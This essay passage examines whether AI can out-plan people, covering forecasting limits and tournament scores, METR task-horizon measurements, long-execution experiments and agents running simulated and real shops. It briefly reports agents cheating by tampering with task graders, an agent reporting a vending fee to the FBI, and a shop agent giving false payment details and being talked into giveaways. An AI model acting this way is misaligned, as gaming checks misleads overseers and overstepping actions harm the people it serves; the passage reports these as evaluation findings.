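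The most serious limit of the Swedish data is their narrow range. The whole table spans 0.8 standard deviations of human ability, and doctors and the heads of large companies differ by 0.35. All of these people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so such small differences among them can't show what would happen with a machine that holds thousands. The data are therefore weak evidence either way, and the claim has to rest on how fast the world becomes unpredictable.

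### What chaos allows

In a chaotic system, a small error in the measurement of the starting state grows exponentially. If it doubles every τ days, an initial error e₀ becomes e₀ · 2^(t/τ) after t days. A forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens after

T = τ · log₂(E / e₀)

days. Now let someone measure the starting state a thousand times more accurately. The new limit is τ · log₂(1000 · E / e₀), which equals T + τ · log₂(1000), or about T + 10τ. If errors double every two days, the gain is about 20 days. A forecast that was good for 10 days is now good for 30, and one that was good for 100 days is now good for 120. A millionfold improvement adds 40 days. As with computing power in search, each multiplication buys only a fixed addition.

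Weather cannot be usefully forecast even 20 days ahead. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so better measurement extends forecasts by less and less. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days, after which forecasts become random.

But the doubling time depends on the system being forecast, not the forecaster. If errors about the demand for furniture doubled once a year, the same thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast by ten years, long enough to cover the whole of many business plans. Barak and Edelman's argument holds only if errors grow quickly in the things planners care about, and evidence from weather forecasting can't show whether they do.

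Planners can also often manage without forecasting particular events. Everyone knows that Stockholm will be colder in January than in July, even though nobody can predict the temperature on a given day next January. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares such knowledge with structural engineering. Engineers can estimate how the risk of a house sliding down a hill depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations, even though they can't say when it will slide. Risk accumulates predictably, so an event with a 1% chance each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century, if the years are independent. Someone deciding whether to build on the hill needs to know the risk but doesn't need to know when the house would slide.

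### How far ahead people have forecast

Research suggests that errors grow much more slowly in political forecasts than in weather forecasts. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied "superforecasters", the people who score best in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times, the team found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, a gain of 240 days from ordinary differences in human skill.

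Evidence on longer periods is scarce because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes, a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

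They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

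The border results are what Barak and Edelman would expect. The nuclear results go against a general rule that skill stops helping with forecasts more than a few years ahead, but they are fragile. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including 4 nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead grew when Iran was assumed to have obtained the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when a nuclear war was assumed.

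The nuclear specialists had knowledge of their subject, but the study did not measure how well they processed information. The result still gives some support to premise 2, because a general AI could have such knowledge about every subject.

### The record of AI forecasters

Until recently, AI systems forecast worse than skilled people. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments in which developers enter bots built on language models. It combines the top bots' forecasts and compares them with the combined forecasts of professional human forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the humans did better.

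| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

Metaculus saw no clear trend after the second quarter of 2025, but in February 2026 it projected that AI systems could pass its professionals by the middle of 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). The gap then nearly closed in the spring comparison, which used 99 questions about events between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the individual rankings, though Metaculus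 warns that luck affects these rankings more than the comparison between teams.

A second source is ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions are generated from statistics such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, where lower is better. By April 2026 many systems were doing well on the statistical questions, but superforecasters led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) cited that lead to dispute claims of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its figures were correct at the time.

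Three months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up data.

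The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates how they would have done on the newer ones. It warns that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in the spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 5 September 2026, a bot became the first AI system to win the cup, taking the summer competition. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus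 outbreak from a ship. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. The cup also gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favors constant updating, and that is easy for a program. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches. It attributes the bots' success to their ability to do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In the chaos calculation, this corresponds to measuring the starting state more accurately.

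### What the scores leave open

None of the AI results reaches beyond a year. The spring tournament covered events up to May, and the cup has a horizon of four months. A new system joins the main ForecastBench ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first score is based only on events a few weeks ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but nobody has tested this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a way to test forecasts without waiting for the events to happen. Researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and have it forecast them, but they would have to make sure its training data contained no hint of what happened.

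Planning also needs conditional forecasts. The factory manager has to know what will happen if the company builds near the port, whereas most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

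Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose companies that build near ports usually prosper. This may be because only prosperous companies can afford the land, in which case buying it would not make the furniture maker prosper. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI systems separate cause from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

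There may not be much accuracy left to gain. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study on predicting American football results and films' box-office takings, points out that prediction markets beat simple statistical models in those areas by only 3% to 6%. He suspects that most of what the markets missed was unpredictable, so AI systems would level off near the best human forecasters.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the odds at about 70 to 30 against this. In his post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their games uncertain, for example by capping team spending on players. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, skilled people reduced the Brier score by 0.13 compared with a naive guess, about three times the reduction in the football data.

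Alexander then estimates how much better the best possible AI forecaster might be, using three analogies, including one to the lead that chess programs have over people. He imagines that a prediction market run by skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. On average, his three hypothetical AI forecasters would have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. He admits that these estimates are rough, but they suggest that even the best possible forecaster would be far from certain about such an event.

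### Doing well without seeing far

A planner may not need to predict far ahead to do well over a long period. Four replies to Barak and Edelman build on this idea.

A planner can correct course by watching what happens and adjusting. If errors double every two days and someone measures the situation every day, the error never exceeds about 1.4 times the measurement error, however long the project lasts. MIRI's *The Problem* relies on this idea in its account of long tasks. Correcting course works where feedback is fast and mistakes are reversible. A manager can change a delivery schedule every morning but can't move a finished factory. Accepting this argument also means giving up part of premise 2, because a planner that corrects course has less use for distant predictions. People can correct course too, so an AI's advantage would lie in attention and speed.

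**Choosing plans that survive many outcomes.** Suppose that a cheap site will earn the furniture maker 10 million if the government builds a railway and lose 6 million if it does not, while a site near the port will earn 5 million either way. The cheap site is better only if the chance of a railway is above 69%. A manager who puts the chance at 50% should choose the port, and so should one with a better forecast of 62%. Robust plans like this make success depend less on foresight, so a better forecaster gains less of an advantage. A machine could still have an edge by testing each plan against thousands of imagined futures, including some that nobody else has thought of, but that edge is limited by the quality of the world model that generates them.

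A planner can also make the world more predictable. The company can sign a ten-year contract for timber instead of forecasting its price. This is a strong reply, because predictability is partly man-made. People can design uncertainty into a system, as sports leagues do, or remove it with contracts, standards and fixed timetables. But removing uncertainty requires money, authority or willing partners, and other people may resist. Large organisations already do it on a scale that no individual can match, so a clever planner without resources gains little from it.

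**Small advantages can compound.** Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 even bets has about an 89% chance of winning more than half of them. Winnings multiply if they are put into the next bet. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, nearly 16 doublings. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it isn't typical. The company FutureSearch started with $100,000 and gained 6% between June and September. Large sums are harder to multiply because big bets move the price.

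Astral Codex Ten makes a broader version of this last reply. It argues that a better forecaster would also be better at choosing which questions to ask and at designing policies, and that these advantages would reinforce one another, so the combined gain could exceed what a few percentage points of accuracy suggest. This seems to be the most damaging reply to Barak and Edelman, because it accepts what they say about prediction. A company whose decisions are slightly better every week can be far ahead after ten years, even if it never foresees anything more than a few months away. But this requires many decisions of similar weight and quick feedback on them, and compounding doesn't help with a choice the company makes only once.

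Another objection, from a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI system needs to find only one long-range scheme that people can't match. This is logically true, but if the outcomes of such schemes are unpredictable, the system can't tell beforehand which one will work and has to bear the losses from those that fail.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated a similar view in testable form. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the outcome they consider most typical, without attaching probabilities. In a passage quoted in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They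 make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes these predictions as already falsified or soon to be. "Already" is too strong for forecasting, because the human team was still slightly ahead in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament and ForecastBench shows parity. A bot did win the summer cup, but it beat individual entrants, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking mainly of teams. Still, their prediction has no deadline, and after a year of such rapid progress it looks much less safe than it did in 2025.

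Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives a 60% probability that AI systems will meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Those humans would work without AI assistance, which makes the test easier for the AI systems than the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. Hackenburg and colleagues report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This contradicts any general claim that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion. Barak and Edelman had suggested something similar when they remarked that an intelligence advantage is of little use in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child.

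This evidence does not quite contradict the narrower prediction, because changing someone's opinion in a debate does not make them act against their interests. Getting someone to donate comes closer to that, since it costs them money, but many donors are glad to have given.

Persuasion may matter more to premise 2 than the forecasting scores do, because it can make the world more predictable. A manager who can persuade the permit office has less need to predict its decision. It is uncertain how far the result applies to officials, who, unlike donors, have rules to follow.

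## Carrying long tasks through to the end

Premise 3 is that a machine can complete a long plan, recovering from errors and surprises. Even if the factory manager's plan is excellent, somebody has to file the forms, follow up with the contractor, and notice in week thirty that the machinery needs a different voltage. A project like this takes thousands of actions, and a few bad ones can ruin it.

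### How small errors add up

Independent errors in carrying out a plan compound like those in a forecast. If a single error ruins the project, an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. Its chance of finishing falls to 50% after

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

steps.

| Reliability per step | Steps until the odds fall to 80% | Steps until the odds fall to 50% |
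|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Cutting an agent's error rate per action to a tenth makes the longest task it can feasibly complete ten times as long. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single actions, but it would let an agent that could only run errands run a small project.

People finish long projects by fixing most of the mistakes they constantly make, not by being right 99.99% of the time. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm, its rate of unrepaired errors is (1 − p)(1 − c) per step. An agent that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine errors out of ten therefore has an even chance of completing 693 steps, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Repairs take extra steps,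 but usually not many.

Like correcting course, checking only works for errors that come to light in time and can be undone. A wrong figure in a permit application may not surface until the authority rejects the application eleven months later. Checking also helps less when the same misunderstanding affects both the work and the check.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and posts new results in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The procedure is as follows:

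1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. Each AI model, connected to suitable tools, attempts every task six times.
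4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. Written out, this is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

where t is the length of the task, T is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

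The horizon measures how much human labour a task requires, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. One of the original paper's main researchers corrected this misreading in a note (METR, 2026). Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The following table combines figures from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with later results from METR.

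| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The original paper found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. It attributed the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better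 reasoning and tool use, which is the kind of improvement premise 3 requires.

### How precise the horizons are

The trend is much more certain than any single estimate. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. The fitted curve can bound a model's ability only if the model fails enough of the longer tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

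In January 2026, METR tried to fix this shortage of hard tasks with a new suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite adds much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their lengths as estimates. If those estimates are wrong, a measured horizon of a work week would be wrong too.

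Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and the statistical method. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task suite and about 3 hours on the new one. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that discourages extreme slopes. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% error is small compared with the confidence intervals and with a doubling every few months.

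Cheating could have a larger effect. An agent can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks the work. METR searches for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR decides the score.

These decisions can change the result substantially because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On a curve that flat, raising success from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon, so a model that passed an extra tenth of the tasks near its limit by cheating would appear able to do jobs twice as long if METR counted those runs as successes. A few broken tasks could similarly halve the horizon.

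### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work. The chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T)

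Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon, T, determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is T · ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32 · T, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 · T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

Ord's model did fairly well on the systems of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured about 15. The model does badly on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes METR measured.

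Letting the failure rate change during a task is one way to describe the discrepancy. If t / T in Ord's model is replaced with (t / T)^k, the failure rate stays constant when k is 1 and falls over time when k is less than 1. The results for Opus 4.5 give a k of about 0.48. This makes Opus 4.5 less reliable than a constant rate would predict on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and more reliable on longer ones. For a task four times as long as that horizon, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of success and the adjusted version gives 26%.

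This could be because some tasks suit a model and others do not, rather than because agents become more careful as they go along. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed in all six attempts at only 1.6% of the tasks. A large share of the failures therefore comes from the model lacking an ability or knowledge that the task requires.

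That matters for premise 3 because the remedy depends on why the model fails. Retrying, or having several instances vote, helps with random slips but does little when a model fails the same task every time. Such a model needs better training or a different method.

People also fail more often at longer tasks. In METR's data, the human professionals had a 50% horizon of under two hours by the same method, so the measure is a poor guide to how long people can sustain work in a career. Some ran out of time or gave up, whereas an employee responsible for opening a factory could not abandon the job so easily. Ord observed that human success fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Opus 4.5's success rate also falls slowly, so this pattern no longer clearly separates people from machines.

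### Experiments on long execution

METR's tasks mix many skills. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the ability to carry out many steps in a row. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

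Many models made almost no mistakes on the first turn but grew less accurate as the task went on. To test whether the models' own earlier errors were misleading them, the researchers rewrote the history of a task to contain more or fewer wrong answers and compared the models' accuracy at the same later turn. The models made more errors when the history contained more of them. A language model continues the text it is given, and text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum.

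Each mistake a model makes on a long task makes the next more likely, so its reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Larger models could carry out more turns, but size alone did not fix the problem. Reasoning models largely avoided it. A version of GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by giving each step to a fresh instance. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle on which Shojaee and colleagues had found that reasoning models began to fail at around eight disks. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each instance was given only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one, so no earlier mistakes could mislead it.

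Several instances worked on every move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were signs of confused reasoning. The small model that did the work, GPT-4.1 mini, made an error on about 0.2% of moves. Without voting, it would have made about 2,000 mistakes in a million moves. If a single vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, the chance that the wrong answer wins by three votes is about

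((1 − p) / p)³

which here comes to 8 in a billion. The chance of even one mistake in the whole puzzle is then about 1%. In the actual run the system made none.

So a long task does not need a model that never errs, and voting required only a few extra answers per move. But the researchers supplied the rule, every move had one correct answer, and each instance had all the relevant information. Someone opening a factory has to work out what the questions are, and not all of them will be small or have known answers. Voting also won't correct a mistake about planning law that all ten instances make.

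### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business makes an agent deal with consequences over weeks or months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench* to test this. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day, none of which is hard by itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in money and inventory, against $844 for the one person who tried the simulation. Its results varied widely, and in its worst run it finished with less than it had started with. Agents assumed that goods had arrived when they had not, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns had little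 to do with whether the agent's context window was full, so a larger working memory would not have prevented them.

Newer models do far better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn around $63,000. The main problem in these runs is now decisions that fall far short of a good strategy, rather than collapse.

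In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the first phase, in spring 2025, a version of Claude handled stock, prices and customers for about a month. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly everyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

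In the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and costs. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acting as chief executive helped less. Customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. When The Wall Street Journal tried out a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent running it to give away its stock, including a games console.

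Procedures are how human companies catch errors too, so needing them is no special weakness of AI. The persuadable shopkeeper is more worrying, because other people were working against the plan, which no amount of care over single steps prevents. (Whether an agent keeps to the goal its owner gave it is the subject of premise 4.)

By September 2026, early users of GPT-6 Astra were reporting that it could keep working on a task for much longer than earlier models. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) claims that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (pieces of text) in a single task. The claim is based on enthusiastic users' impressions rather than measurement, but a similar claim about the agents of 2025 would not have been believable.

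### Benchmarks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases part of his criticism on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program grades every task, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake severely. All these differences would tend to make an agent look more capable than it would be in real work. A factory project needs a budget, a contractor and a permit office, and the builders can't keep redoing the foundations of a machine hall until they get them right.

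METR agrees that its tasks are tidy and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. It also says its human timings are probably too long for someone who already knows the job, because its professionals started each task without prior context. A two-hour task in the suite would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee may need much less.

Marcus raises a separate objection to the 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all, and that reliability has been the key problem of generative AI. He is right that nobody would hire a manager who completes half of all projects, but a 50% success rate can still be useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. If checking a result takes a tenth of the time needed to produce it, an owner can let the agent try every task and do the failed half by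 hand. The objection is strongest when failures do serious harm or are hard to spot, as is often the case in long projects. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most long projects involve deciding what is worth doing, and these results suggest that models are improving at this more slowly than at work a program can grade.

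METR has also compared what people and agents achieve with larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a highly optimised method that volunteers had used to set a record in March 2026. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% of speed. Each model could spend up to $10,000, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. No model was as cost-effective as a person beyond a budget of about $3,300, and some were not at any budget. Agents were good value for small improvements but fell behind as the work got harder. However, the estimate of human costs is very uncertain and rests partly on interviews with two contributors.

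The best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI, which has measured how its coding agents do on its own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these rates of unaided success:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so people and agents did much of this work together.

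In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

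Part of this gap comes from measuring task time differently. Naam acknowledges an earlier estimate that specialists may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than its professionals did. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three or four, which a trend that doubles every four months would close in seven or eight months. Naam's other claim, that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than forecast, would weaken the argument for general AI more.

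OpenAI's figures support him at an 80% success rate but not at 50%. If each band of tasks is placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, a METR-style curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October figures give about 2 hours 10 minutes, a doubling every five months, which is a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

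Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rates down. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so faulty assignments lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. Even so, it is plausible that agents are quickly getting better at finishing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly getting better at finishing short ones nearly every time.

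### From a week to a month

Forecasts of when AI systems will complete month-long tasks depend mostly on which of these measurements one extrapolates and at what rate. The table assumes that a month has 167 working hours, that a year has 2,000, and that each trend continues unchanged.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% | Year-long tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: 40 hours in September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
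| METR: 40 hours in September 2026 | 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| OpenAI's research tasks: 2.2 hours in October 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |

The starting points differ by a factor of 18, but with doubling times this short, the projected dates for month-long tasks are only about two years apart. A slowdown would make a bigger difference. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks took 19 months to double, as the 80% horizon did on the rough calculation above, it would not reach a month until about 2036.

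Some forecasters expect faster progress than the table shows. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, by the AI Futures Project, AI systems complete software tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. According to Naam, the scenario's estimates are more than 100 times the lengths seen in real research work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, returned in November 2026 to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. He reasons that AI systems will speed up AI research, so the doubling time will shrink.

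In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says people are right to shorten their timelines, but he thinks some are overdoing it. He gives less than even odds that AI systems will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he would be surprised if nothing close to that happened by the end of 2028. Marcus doubts that the curves will continue, particularly at 95% or 99% reliability.

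It may also become hard to define a month-long task. METR counts work as one long task only if it cannot easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand short tasks. Few month-long jobs are both indivisible and done by one person. The furniture maker would divide the factory project among a lawyer, an architect and a dozen others, and have a manager check the results. Agents with a one-week horizon could do most of those pieces if someone divided the project well and caught the failures. But dividing the project and checking the results would still take the kind of judgement that METR found models weakest at.

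## Setting goals and holding to them

Premise 4 is that a machine can set goals and hold to them. This takes four abilities, and someone can have one without the others. The furniture maker's manager has to:

- derive subgoals from the owner's goal, such as getting the permit before the machinery arrives
- choose which problem is worth pursuing, for example whether a factory abroad is the best way to raise sales at all
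- keep to the goal for years while easier things compete for attention
- revise the plan, or even the goal, when the evidence demands it

Holding firmly to a goal makes it harder to revise that goal. A manager who never gives up will finish more good projects but also more bad ones, so a machine that is only more persistent than a person has no clear advantage.

### The human record

People tend to prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These correspond to yearly interest rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, so people were far more impatient about the coming month than about the distant future.

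A common formula for this pattern is

V = A / (1 + k·D)

where V is how much a reward is worth to someone now, A is its size, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 0.2 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $92. When the same choice lies 30 days ahead, the $110 wins by 15.3 to 14.3. The person therefore plans to wait and then changes their mind when the day comes. A planner that multiplies rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, like the one Jiang and colleagues studied, never reverses itself in this way. Language-model agents contain no such formula, so only experiments can show how consistent they are.

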